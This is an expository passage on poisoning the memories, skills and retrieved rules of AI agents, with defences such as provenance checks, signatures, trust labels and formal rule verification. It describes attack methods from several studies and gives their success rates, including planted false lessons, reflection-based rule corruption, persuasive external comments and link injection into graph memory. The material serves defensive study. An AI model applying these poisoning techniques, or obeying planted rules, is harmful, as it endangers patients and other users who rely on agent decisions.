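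The figure of 50 counts attempts and doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical, such as an executive who signs a large contract because of a biased recommendation. The company says that results varied between assistants and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Microsoft sells a security product that it recommends for finding these links and an assistant that the links target, so it has reasons both to stress the threat and to play it down.

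### False lessons from experience

Some agents save records of past tasks and repeat what worked. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) exploited this in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent reads a document containing code and runs the code, which builds a memory of 110 lessons. Of these, 100 are sound, and ten have labels such as "validated" and "safe" but recommend unsafe shortcuts, like skipping a data check and recording it as passed.

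Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. Of the 48 lessons it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were false, although false lessons made up only 9% of the memory. The agent combines the results of two searches, one by shared words and one by similarity of meaning, so a false lesson needs to rank highly in only one of them to be retrieved.

The 47.9% is a retrieval rate, like the 85% for planted rules in the military simulation, and doesn't measure how often the agent took the shortcuts. Srivastava and He wrote both the lessons and the requests, on overlapping subjects such as data cleaning and anonymisation. They suggest having the agent sign the lessons it learns itself and ranking risky-looking ones lower, but they tested neither idea.

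A signature would not stop an attack in which the agent writes the false rule itself. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, target agents that reflect on past cases and turn them into general rules. The attacker, an ordinary user, submits unusual cases, each solved by a method m. The method gives the right answer in the submitted case but seldom works on ordinary tasks:

E[S(t, m)] < ε

Here S(t, m) is 1 if m solves task t and 0 if it doesn't, E is the average over ordinary tasks, and ε is a small number. The attacker adds a warning that something terrible would have happened without m. For drug X, the attacker might use the case of a patient with a score of 20 for whom specialists rightly continued the drug, and warn that stopping it would have been fatal. The agent might conclude that it should continue drug X in patients with low scores.

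Wang and colleagues write the change to the agent's memory M as

M(new) = M(old) ∪ R(H)

where H is the history of cases and R is the reflection step that draws rules from them. A filter that checks H finds a correct solution to a real problem. The false rule first appears in the output of R, after the filter has done its work.

The table compares the agents' accuracy when their memory was built from normal experience with their accuracy after the attack. LangChain and OpenClaw are the software frameworks that ran the agents.

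| Task | GPT-4o in LangChain | GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9% → 38.6% | 98.9% → 28.6% |
| Medicine | 85.7% → 44.9% | 93.1% → 69.4% |
| Using tools | 99.1% → 87.7% | 100% → 96.5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable. The mathematics results fit this, but GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than GPT-4o on the other two tasks, and the two models ran in different frameworks. LENS relied on true documents, whereas this attack uses correct solutions with invented warnings, so a filter that checked the warnings might catch some cases. Like the attack on shared graph memory, this one reaches other users only if they share the memory.

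*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two more ways to produce an overly broad rule. In SkillPoison, the attacker takes accounts of real successes and removes the conditions under which the method was appropriate, so the agent learns the method without them. The paper's own attack targets a defence that learns from attacks. The attacker submits a genuine attack, which the defence correctly identifies, but the rule it learns is so broad that it also blocks legitimate actions. Because the defence still stops the original attack, an administrator who tested it only on attacks would find nothing wrong.

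### How threat catalogues class these attacks

Microsoft classifies its case under two techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They are prompt injection and "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which has a subcategory for memory. Liu and colleagues note that OWASP, a software security organisation, lists goal hijacking and supply-chain compromise among the top risks for agents.

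These categories describe how an attack gets in or what it does to the agent, and none separates rules from facts. Microsoft's definition of memory poisoning covers both unauthorised instructions and false "facts". If someone published a dosing skill with drug X's limit changed to 15, it would count as a supply-chain compromise because of how it reached the hospital. It would fit goal hijacking poorly, since the agent would still be trying to prescribe safely. A hospital that logged incidents under these categories could count its poisoned skills and memories, but it would have to add a label to count those that contained a false rule.

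## Tracing who may state a rule

Consistency and applicability checks can't establish whether drug X's genuine threshold is 30 or 15. A system can also use *provenance*, a record of where a statement came from and who was entitled to make it, to choose between them. If only the hospital's drug committee may set thresholds, the system can reject a threshold of 15 from anyone else without having to determine whether 15 is medically safe.

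### Ontology hijacking

The web of linked data had this problem long before AI agents did. Linked data consists of statements that publishers put on the web in a common format, so that programs can combine them. Anyone can publish statements about anyone else's terms. FOAF, short for "friend of a friend", is a popular vocabulary that defines a class of people, foaf:Person. Suppose an unrelated website publishes this line:

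foaf:Person ⊑ ex:EvilEntity

A site could publish a rule that every foaf:Person is an evil entity. If another site lists Fred as a foaf:Person, a program that pools the two sites will conclude that Fred is evil, along with everyone else in the class. Polleres and colleagues, who give this example, point out that a single line of this sort could affect millions of people in a large collection without changing any statement about an individual.

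They also consider a line that puts foaf:Person under the class of things that cannot exist. A consistency check would detect this line but probably miss the one about evil entities.

Hogan, Harth and Polleres (2008), in *Scalable Authoritative OWL Reasoning on a Billion Triples*, named this problem *ontology hijacking*. Their definition compares the conclusions a program draws with and without one source, s. Let A′ be the facts from all the other sources, T′ the general definitions from those sources, and T the definitions once s has added its own. Then s hijacks a term if it has no authority over that term and

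Cl(T, A′) ≠ Cl(T′, A′)

where Cl is the set of conclusions about individuals. In other words, an outsider's definition changes what follows from other people's data. Without the condition about authority, this would only say that the new definition has some reach, as the drug X edit does. Hogan, Harth and Polleres (2009), in *Scalable authoritative owl reasoning for the web*, describe hijacking as something they observed in real web data.

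### Authoritative reasoning

Their remedy ignores a definition unless it comes from the right document. Each term in linked data is a web address, and a document has authority over a term if the term's address leads to that document. The address of foaf:Person leads to the FOAF specification, so FOAF's publishers decide what follows from being a foaf:Person. The program works in five steps:

1. It separates the general definitions from the statements about individuals, and keeps track of which document each definition came from.
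2. For each definition, it finds the term that triggers it. The evil-entity line applies to anything listed as a foaf:Person, so its trigger is foaf:Person.
3. It looks up which document the trigger's address leads to.
4. It keeps the definition only if that document contains it.
5. It applies the remaining definitions to all the statements about individuals.

The evil-entity line fails at step 4. FOAF's own statement that every person is a "spatial thing" passes, because the FOAF specification contains it.

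Whether the program accepts a rule depends on whose term triggers it. A company may publish "every employee of ours is a foaf:Person" because the trigger is the company's own term, so the rule affects only data that use that term. DBpedia, a dataset extracted from Wikipedia, declares its class of people equivalent to FOAF's, which implies a rule in each direction. The program accepts the rule that DBpedia's people are FOAF people, but rejects the reverse, which would let DBpedia reclassify everyone whom other sites list under FOAF.

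Hogan, Harth and Polleres tested the method in 2008 on 1.1 billion statements from 6.5 million sources. Loading the definitions and checking their authority took about six and a half hours. The program then derived 1.925 billion new statements in just under ten hours. In another test, nine computers took three and a half hours to derive about a billion new statements from a billion statements in four million documents. Polleres and colleagues estimate that omitting the authority check would have produced 55 times as many.

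That figure counts conclusions rather than errors. Some of the extra conclusions would have been true, because an outsider's definition can be sound. The estimate therefore shows how many conclusions outside definitions can add, but not how many of those definitions are wrong or malicious.

A hospital could apply the same test to drug X by naming one document as the authority on the drug's threshold. The system would then ignore a "revised edition" from any other source, whatever its date.

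### When outsiders' definitions are useful

Hogan later wrote in the forum thread *What is ontology hijacking?* that a less pejorative name might have been better, because the term covers several kinds of outside definition. Some are useful mappings between vocabularies, some are well-meant mistakes, some work for one application but not in general, and some could be malicious. Hogan admitted that the method could not tell these cases apart.

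Even FOAF's publishers are hijackers by this definition, because their specification declares FOAF's class of agents equivalent to a class in another vocabulary, Dublin Core. This changes what can be inferred from Dublin Core's data. Hogan reported that FOAF's publishers did not agree that vocabularies should avoid such statements.

Another participant in the thread objected that almost any interesting mapping between ontologies would count as hijacking. This is a serious drawback. If two hospitals use different drug vocabularies, a third party may be the only one willing to connect them, and authoritative reasoning would ignore part of that work. Hogan suggested asking the vocabulary's owner to adopt the mapping. That works if the owner responds, but it can leave a correct definition unused for a long time.

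*Context-dependent reasoning* partly avoids this drawback by limiting where each definition applies. From 2008, the search engine Sindice reasoned about each document separately, using only the ontologies that the document imported. Few documents list their imports, so Sindice also treated each document as importing the ontologies that define the terms it uses. A profile page that mentions foaf:Person therefore imports the FOAF specification but not the website with the evil-entity line. Someone who wants an outside mapping can import it without imposing it on anyone else. Sindice applied the method to more than 700 million documents.

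However, Sindice accepted everything a document imported, including definitions that authoritative reasoning would reject. It also couldn't easily combine facts from different documents, as an agent must when it applies a guideline to a patient's record.

A retriever can also give an agent an attacker's text without anyone choosing to trust it, whereas in Sindice a document's author chose the imports, at least indirectly.

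### Persuasion without new facts

Agents also read comments, emails and support tickets, where authority depends on who wrote each entry. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, studied how outsiders' comments affect *typed decision models*, which read a case and return only a probability, a choice from a list, or a score. The main model in the study was Jev, made by the company TypeSafe.

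Wang and colleagues write the correct decision as D\* = R(F), where F is the facts of the case and R is the rule that the question sets. Their attack, LEVER, adds at most ten comments labelled as external. No comment may state a new fact about the case, contradict the record, change the question, dictate an answer or claim authority. The comments therefore leave F, R and the correct decision unchanged. If the model was right before the comments and changes its decision after them, the new decision is wrong.

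A language model writes the comments using four "levers":

- Reinterpret a fact that is already in the record.
- Add a reasoning step, a condition or an exception.
- Argue for a different reading of the question's criterion.
- Make a wrong answer look better supported.

A separate model, which isn't told the correct answer, discards any comment that breaks the restrictions. The attack then builds on whichever comments move the target furthest, with at most 100 queries per case.

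The tactic closest to rule corruption is arguing for a different reading of the criterion. For drug X, a comment might argue that "below 30" should apply only to patients whose kidneys are still getting worse. The comment leaves the guideline intact but changes when the model applies it. This tactic accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment, though the attack still worked without it.

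LEVER reversed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%), counting only those that crossed the boundary by a clear margin. A model that took no part in the attack confirmed that 65 of the 75 reversals had followed the restrictions. LEVER's confirmed success rate against Jev was highest, at 59.7%, on questions that required an overall judgment about a long story, compared with 17.6% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Five other models did worse, with 47% to 67% of their correct decisions reversed.

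Defences that relied on reading comments helped only partly. An instruction to treat the comments as unverified opinions blocked 41 of the 75 previously successful attacks. Another defence had Jev check whether any comment reinterpreted the rule, and discarded the comments if one did. It caught 46 of 51 comments that reframed the criterion. When Wang and colleagues reran the attack against this defence, LEVER mostly switched to other levers and still reversed 8 of 60 decisions.

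### The Provenance Gate and its costs

Their own defence, the Provenance Gate, ignores what outsiders write. The application labels each added entry as authorised or unauthorised, and the gate then works as follows:

1. It gets the model's decision from the record and the authorised entries alone.
2. It returns this decision, and reports an attempted manipulation if the unauthorised entries would have changed it.
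3. If the authorised entries changed the decision, it also asks the model whether they altered the rule rather than the facts. Unless the model says no, the case goes to a person.

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev and all 225 on the other models. This follows from the design, because text that never enters the trusted query cannot change its answer. The gate needs at most one extra query. When there are no authorised entries, it needs none, because the application already has the earlier decision.

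The gate's main drawback is that it also ignores outsiders who are right. If a patient's relative points out an error in the record, the decision won't change until an authorised reviewer accepts the correction. The gate can also delay authorised changes by misclassifying a new fact as a new rule. This never happened with Jev in a small test of 18 records, but the smallest model wrongly held back 45.5% of authorised changes. If the model's answer without the comments is wrong, the gate returns the wrong answer.

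Wang and colleagues' gate can't detect unlabelled text that someone has inserted into the record, or false entries from an authorised source that an attacker has taken over. They exclude both situations, though both matter for knowledge bases. The gate also relies on the rule coming with the question, out of the attacker's reach. An agent that retrieves its rules would need a reliable label on each guideline as well as on each comment.

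### An experiment with building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested provenance labels on rules that a system retrieves. The system, LightRAG, searches both passages and a graph built from them. It answered 150 questions about requirements in the UK government's guidance on its building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The hypotheses, tests and success thresholds were recorded before the first attack.

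The attacker could only add documents. An attack counted as successful if, in at least two of three runs, the answer gave the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, 33 of 150 attacks on the text succeeded (22%). Attacks aimed at relations in the graph succeeded on 22 questions, contrary to the prediction in the thesis that they would do better.

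Three more cases used invented amendments. In all 18 answers, the model presented the false value as the current requirement. The scoring often marked these answers correct because they also gave the genuine value as the old one, even though a builder who followed them would use the false value.

The thesis then tested three defences, alone and in every combination:

- A *provenance filter* compares each passage's source with a list of approved files. The list includes a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Passages from other files rank so low that they don't reach the model.
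- A graph check removes relations that contradict a table of official values.
- A citation check tests whether the cited passages support each sentence of the answer, and withholds the answer if they don't.

The table gives results for the attack on the graph. It counts refusals as wrong answers.

| Defence | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, other questions |
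|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The citation check lowered the attack success rate largely by blocking answers. It blocked them because it could not confirm them, never because it found a passage that contradicted them, and it failed to confirm most of the correct ones. Adding the check to the provenance filter reduced attack success to zero, but the system then answered fewer than a quarter of the poisoned questions.

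In a separate test on the unpoisoned collection, accuracy was the same with and without the provenance filter, though the margin of error only just met the thesis's standard for "no worse". The equal accuracy isn't surprising, because every genuine document was on the approved list and got the same bonus, which couldn't change their order. A variant that used the graph differently to spot suspicious passages lowered accuracy by 32 points.

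A genuine document that nobody has approved yet is a harder test for the filter. The thesis therefore added a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 of these questions correctly without the amendment, 16 with it on the approved list, and 17 with it in the collection but off the list. Leaving the amendment off the list did not reduce the number of correct answers, because the filter failed to keep it out.

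When LightRAG builds its graph, it writes a description of each entity and relation, and may merge material from several documents into one description. The descriptions don't record their sources, so the filter couldn't remove them. In 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace, that wording reached the model through the descriptions, and it never appeared in a passage. In two attacks that got past the filter, the planted false claim was also always in the descriptions and never in the passages.

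He recommends approving documents before the system builds its index. That should stop planted text from entering the descriptions, but it would also keep out genuine amendments until someone approves them. The score on the 20 questions might then fall towards 3, which is a better guide to how much strict provenance hurts performance when approval is slow.

The thesis tested only one system with one language model, and it did not test the defences against the more successful attack on the text. The comparison is still useful because it reports refusals and lost accuracy as well as attack success. Judged on attack success alone, the citation check would have looked nearly as good as the provenance filter.

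### Recording and signing sources

W3C's PROV standard can record the kind of source information that LightRAG's graph lacks. PROV describes *entities* (such as a guideline), *activities* (such as a revision) and *agents* (the people or programs responsible). A record for drug X could show that a named pharmacist, acting for the drug committee, made the revision on 3 March that produced the seventh edition. PROV-O is an ontology for expressing such records, so a program can query them along with the rest of the graph.

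Adding these records to a working system takes some care. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an industrial graph in which more than 270 tools already read a simple source label. Its developers put the detailed PROV-O records in a separate graph and left the labels unchanged, so those tools kept working. Some systems need less detail. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) explains why a system that keeps most of its knowledge in one central store uses a simpler scheme.

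A PROV record is itself a set of statements, so an attacker who can edit the guideline may also be able to edit its history. A *digital signature* makes this harder. The drug committee uses a secret key to produce a code from the guideline's exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes the 30 to 15, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a valid one without the secret key.

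Developers already use signatures to control agents' tools. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that signs a request to use a tool only after the request passes a set of policy checks. Special hardware keeps the secret key out of the language model's reach, so an attacker who misleads the model still can't sign whatever they like.

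*Nanopublications* apply the idea to single statements. Each one packages a small claim with a record of where the claim came from and who published it, and publishers can sign the package. If "drug X, withheld below, 30" were a nanopublication, an agent that retrieved only that statement could still check its source. If only the whole guideline were signed, a program that split it into passages could separate the statement from the signature.

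A valid signature shows who signed a statement, but the system also needs a record of who is entitled to sign it. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) proposes a registry of trusted policies, stored separately from the text an agent reads. Under this design, a document gains no authority from being labeled a "system policy". The registry would also need to record which edition is current, because the signature on a superseded guideline remains valid and an attacker could put the old edition back without forging anything.

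### Summaries that lose their source

When an agent summarises a conversation or saves a lesson for later, the new text may leave out where the information came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can turn something it read on an outside page into an apparent record of the user's own habits. Similarly, "a website claims the limit for drug X is 15" might become "the limit for drug X is 15" in the agent's notes, which looks like an established rule.

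*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the claim may survive unchanged even though the system has lost the information that would show how much authority it deserves. A later check of the wording can't recover that information. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) summarises a proof by Louck that defences based on a memory's content or chain of derivation can't be fully reliable once this sort of rewriting is possible. The system must instead attach the text's origin when it first stores the text.

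*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes one way to do this. The system labels each item by the channel it arrived through, such as an authenticated user or an approved tool, and never by what the text claims about itself. A summary then takes the lowest label among its sources:

trust(summary) = min over sources i of trust(i)

An item's label can be raised only if several trusted parties independently approve the item. Otherwise, a user must authorise the particular action that relies on it. The paper checks this design in all 3,270 states that its simplified model of an agent can reach, and finds none in which an untrusted item alone is enough to authorise an important action.

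The guarantee covers actions, such as sending a payment, but not misleading answers. If an agent only tells a clinician that drug X is suitable, the design shows the sources and leaves the judgment to the clinician.

Taking the lowest label also makes many summaries less useful. If GraphRAG summarises a group of ten drugs from nine approved guidelines and one anonymous web page, the whole summary becomes untrusted, including the parts drawn from the guidelines. The system could summarise approved and unapproved material separately, but it would then lose some of the connections that a graph is supposed to provide.

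Xu and colleagues tested a similar defence that matches the risk of an action to the authority of the memories behind it. Some attacks succeeded every time without this defence, but it stopped every unauthorised high-risk action as long as the labels on sources and risks were intact. LightRAG's descriptions lacked these labels.

### Genuine records, chosen by someone else

A system can check the source of every record an agent reads and still miss an attack on how those records were selected. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied memories shared by several people or agents. Each writer can add links as well as records, and the links help determine which records the agent reads. In their example, an agent must send money to whichever of two authors was born first. An attacker adds six links that push a genuine but irrelevant passage to the top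 of the results, and the agent pays the wrong author.

HippoRAG 2 uses the links to score each record, and the agent reads the k records with the highest scores. Fei and colleagues show that an attacker can get record w selected, to a close approximation, when

π(w) + κ > m

Here π(w) is record w's score before the attack, κ is the score the new links add, and m is the score of the last record selected. If m is 0.05 and π(w) is 0.04, the links need to add just over 0.01. The attacker doesn't have to state anything false or get any of their own records into the results.

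An attacker could add links that raise the ranking of drug Y's genuine guideline, which sets a limit of 15, until it displaces drug X's guideline in a search for drug X. Every document the agent then reads is authentic, so a provenance check would pass the rule, although an applicability check might detect that it concerns another drug.

Fei and colleagues tried to repair the provenance check by discarding any selected record close to a suspicious link. This was worse than having no defence. The attacker's links ended next to genuine records, so the system discarded those too. The correct record stayed in the results for 17% of attacked questions, compared with 50% without the repair.

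Their better solution, the *own-records rule*, counts a link only if it touches a record belonging to the person who added it. They tested it on Graphiti, another graph memory, set to rank facts by how often people mention them. An attacker who resubmitted a few of another user's facts made the agent get 70% of its 66 previously correct answers wrong. The rule prevented all but one of these errors. In a memory shared by two speakers, it didn't reduce the share of relevant records that the system found. It still requires a graph that stores who added each link.

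### Insiders and compromised authorities

If a member of the drug committee changes 30 to 15 and signs the new edition, a provenance check will pass it, because it comes from the right source and the signature is valid. An outsider who steals the committee's key can do the same. In authoritative reasoning, whoever controls the web address of foaf:Person controls what a reasoner infers about anything classed as a foaf:Person, whether they own the address or have broken into the server.

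A hospital can reduce this risk by letting fewer people and programs edit the rules. Giving agents read-only access removes one route, and requiring two people to approve each threshold prevents a single dishonest employee or stolen key from being enough to change it. The second person must review the threshold independently, since signing whatever the first one sends adds no protection.

Accidental edits get past provenance checks in the same way. A provenance filter would probably have accepted the edit that switched off the lead-test alert in Boston, though a reliable signed log would at least have shown who made the change and when.

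## Testing the rules themselves

A provenance check will pass a wrong rule if an authorised person signed it, so somebody has to examine the rule itself. *Rule verification* means testing a rule set for conflicts, gaps, redundancy and departures from its intended content. Software has searched for the first three since the early 1980s. Detecting departures is harder because the software needs something outside the rule set to compare it with.

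### Checking an expert system's rules

An *expert system* is a program that applies hand-written rules to decisions in a specialised field. Stanford's ONCOCIN advised doctors on treating cancer patients in trials of experimental therapies. Each of its rules listed the drugs and drug combinations it applied to, which is the rule's scope. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that checked these rules while the system was still under construction:

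1. It groups the rules that set the same value for the same drug and combination, such as a dose.
2. It lists every condition that the group uses.
3. It builds a table of all the possible combinations of those conditions.
4. It reports any combination for which the rules give different answers, the same answer twice, or no answer.

In their example, seven rules set the dose of one drug based on three conditions, each with two possible values, which makes eight combinations. The program found a conflict in one combination, a redundant pair of rules in another, and no rule for two more.

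CHECK, a program that Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) describe in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, also looks for faults in chains of rules. This table shows the main problems, using invented rules for drug X:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict: two rules give different results for the same case | "Withhold below 30" and "give from 20 to 40" |
| Redundancy: two rules give the same result for the same cases | The same limit entered twice |
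| Subsumption: one rule covers every case of a narrower rule with the same result | "Withhold below 30" and "withhold below 15" |
| Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its start | "High-risk patients may not have drug X" and "patients who may not have drug X are high-risk" |
| Missing rule: no rule covers a possible case | "Withhold below 30" and "give above 30", with nothing for exactly 30 |
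| Unreachable rule: no case can ever meet its conditions | "Withhold if the score is below zero" |

Some of these checks find faults that a consistency check would miss. A search for unreachable rules could have found the two impossible conditions that switched off the lead-test alert in Boston. A subsumption check would report "withhold below 15" beside "withhold below 30", so it would detect a laxer limit that an attacker had added to the genuine one.

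Deleting a condition from a rule can also create a detectable overlap with other rules. *Rule Subsumption* gives an example from SACON, an expert system for structural engineering. Three correct rules predicted metal fatigue at different levels of stress, each requiring a minimum number of loading cycles. The rule set also contained a faulty version without the cycle requirement, which covered every case of the three correct rules. This overlap exposed the mistake, but a subsumption check would have found nothing if the faulty version had replaced the correct rules.

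Suwa and colleagues point out that only a conflict is sure to be an error. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone updates one and forgets the other, and a "missing" rule may concern a combination that makes no medical sense. Their program therefore lists possible errors for an expert to judge. They report that conflicts and redundancies in ONCOCIN generally arose because a rule had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table. This is an accidental version of stretching a rule's scope, and the check could detect it because the table also contained the rules that belonged there. They don't say how many errors the program found or missed, so it is hard to judge how thorough it was.

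Commercial software still includes such checks. Progress' *Analyze rules*, part of the manual for a business-rules product, tells users to look for conflicts, gaps and loops before they put rules into use.

### Overlaps and gaps in decision tables

Businesses often write their rules as a *decision table*, in which each row is a rule and each column is a condition or a result. ONCOCIN's checker listed combinations, which is awkward when a condition is a number with thousands of possible values. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) solves this by treating each rule as a box. If a table depends on kidney score and age, a row for scores from 30 to 60 and ages from 18 to 65 is a rectangle, and each extra condition adds a dimension.

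Let Tₖ(x) mean that case x meets all the conditions in row k. A table with p rows is complete if

for every x: T₁(x) or T₂(x) or … or Tₚ(x)

and free of overlap if no x meets the conditions of two rows at once. In terms of boxes, an overlap is a region that two boxes share, and a gap is a region that no box covers. To find overlaps, the program works through the columns:

1. It sorts all the points in the first column where a rule's range starts or ends.
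2. It moves along these points, keeping a list of the rules whose ranges are currently open.
3. Whenever a range ends, it takes the rules on the list and repeats the process on the next column.
4. Any rules still together after the last column overlap, and the program reports the largest such sets.

The search for gaps is similar, but looks for stretches between neighbouring points where no rule applies.

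Calvanese and colleagues tested the method on nine tables derived from loan records, with about 500 to 1,500 rules and three to seven columns. The original tables had no overlaps or gaps. The researchers picked 10% of the rules and widened one condition in each to create overlaps, or narrowed one to create gaps. Finding the overlaps took 0.2 to 31 seconds, and finding the gaps took 0.2 to 18 seconds.

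The length of the list also matters, since a person has to read it. For the largest seven-column table, the program listed 371 sets of overlapping rules. A second program, which imitated a commercial editor's output, listed 62,217 because it repeated the same overlap many times.

These tests show that the method is fast enough for large tables. They provide less evidence about attacks, because the researchers altered each rule without adjusting its neighbours, and such careless edits are the most likely to leave an overlap or a gap.

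### The drug X edit in a decision table

Suppose the hospital's table has two rows: "below 30, withhold" and "30 or above, give". An attacker who wants a threshold of 15 could edit the table in several ways:

| Edit | What the checks report | Effect on the 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit in the "withhold" row only | A gap from 15 to 30 | 40 have no decision |
| Lower the limit in the "give" row only | A conflict from 15 to 30 | 40 have two opposite decisions |
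| Lower the limit in both rows | Nothing | 40 change from "withhold" to "give" |
| Add a row, "below 15, withhold" | A subsumed row | No change |

Lowering both limits takes only one more edit than lowering one, and it passes every check. The new table covers each score exactly once, with no redundant or unreachable rows and no chain of rules that could be circular. These checks examine only how the rules fit together, so a boundary at 15 passes just as a boundary at 30 does. If the second row were "otherwise, give", the attacker would need to change only one number.

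Many tables allow overlaps and settle them with a precedence rule, such as "the highest matching row wins". For these tables, Calvanese and colleagues treat a row as faulty if a higher-priority row *masks* it by covering all of its cases. If an attacker put "give drug X to everyone" at the top, that row would mask the genuine limit, and the check would report it. But a forged exception for patients who have taken the drug before covers only some of the patients who score below 30. The genuine row would still apply to the rest, so the table would pass the check.

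### Comparing two versions of the rules

The hospital could compare the new rules with the old ones instead. If R(x) is the decision that the old rules give for case x, and R′(x) is the decision under the new rules, the comparison looks for

D = {x : R(x) ≠ R′(x)}

For drug X, D contains the 40 patients for whom the decision changes from "withhold" to "give". The idea is old. Suwa and colleagues mention that EMYCIN, a 1980 toolkit for building expert systems, could compare a system's results with stored "correct" results for earlier cases.

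This comparison tests decisions rather than wording. If an attacker left the 30 alone but changed the formula for the kidney score, or removed drug X from the class of drugs the limit covers, the decisions for some patients would still change. The old run must use the old definitions and hierarchy as well as the old rule, or the change will affect both runs equally and the comparison won't detect it.

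A small set of test cases can miss the edit. If 4% of patients score between 15 and 30, the chance that a random sample of n patients includes none of them is 0.96ⁿ, which is 44% for 20 patients and about 2% for 100. Almost any sample would miss an exception written for a single patient.

If the rules are in formal logic, an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together, can search all possible cases. Given the condition R(s) ≠ R′(s), it would return a score for which the two versions disagree, such as 20. If it found that no such score exists, the versions would be equivalent. The solver can't show how many real patients the change affects, so the two methods complement each other.

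Neither method shows which version is right. Comparing the rules before and after the FDA revised its metformin labelling in 2016 would also have produced a list of newly eligible patients. Someone with medical knowledge has to check what evidence supports the 40 changed decisions.

People are also bad at working out what a change does without help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a tool for analysing the policies that determine who may use which resources in a cloud system. The tool computes exactly which requests a policy allows, then uses a language model to simplify the description. When people were tested on reviewing policy changes, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%. A clear description of drug X's new rule, such as "patients who score from 15 to 29 can now have the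 drug", might help a reviewer in the same way, but it wouldn't help them tell a forged revision from a genuine one.

Another approach is to write down properties that every version must have, then try to prove that the current version has them. In the 2000s, the European Protocure project did this with clinical guidelines, including one on jaundice in newborns. Researchers translated the guidelines into a formal language and used a theorem prover to check their properties. Translating them also exposed ambiguous or incomplete passages. For drug X, a suitable property might be "no patient with severe kidney disease receives the drug". Lowering the threshold to 15 would violate this property, as long as the definition of severe kidney disease came from outside the edited guideline.

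### Translating policies into logic

Solvers and theorem provers need rules in a formal language, but most policies are in ordinary prose. Language models have made translation much cheaper, and companies now sell the result as a safeguard for AI systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its Automated Reasoning checks generally available in 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how they work:

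1. A language model splits a policy document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. The program then merges these into one policy model.
2. Software looks for contradictory rules and unused variables. People can also read the rules in structured English and run test questions.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C.
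4. If the translations agree, an SMT solver compares them with the policy model M.

The main verdicts are "valid" if C must be true given M and P, "invalid" if C must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either. A fourth verdict, "impossible", means the premises contradict the policy.

For a patient who scores 20, the answer "this patient can have drug X" is invalid if M contains the genuine rules, "withhold below 30" and "give at 30 or above". The solver can identify the rule that the answer breaks, so the chatbot can revise its answer.

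An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-answer pairs, three times each, using policy models that nobody had corrected by hand. They report a *soundness* of 99.4%, defined as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

The system made 1,689 decisions, 558 of them about wrong answers. It approved 10 of the wrong answers, or 1.8%, and only 14.9% of the right ones. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards caution. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) could therefore mislead readers. On this benchmark, the system classified 42.4% of all answers correctly.

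Caution may still be a reasonable choice for a hospital, because it can pass a refused approval to a person. When An and colleagues let a chatbot revise its answers using the system's feedback, the share of answers marked valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds on policies from six businesses. The same system judged the revisions, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the answers improved.

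The system can also find problems in the policy. In a case study of an airline's refund rules, one passage ruled out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another allowed refunds for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation had missed that the second was an exception to the first, and the system showed the conflict by returning an "impossible" verdict. After people spent several hours correcting this and other problems, wrong approvals on a set of 62 tests fell from two to none, and the share of right answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The people making the corrections had access to about two thirds of the tests, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller.

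Other systems automate more of the review. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access policies. A program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and policies that have no effect, while a language model judges whether the result matches the original text. *interwhen* (2026) turns policies into code that checks an agent's work. Because inspecting that code by hand takes expertise, it uses the proof language Lean to help verify it.

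### How accurate the translations are

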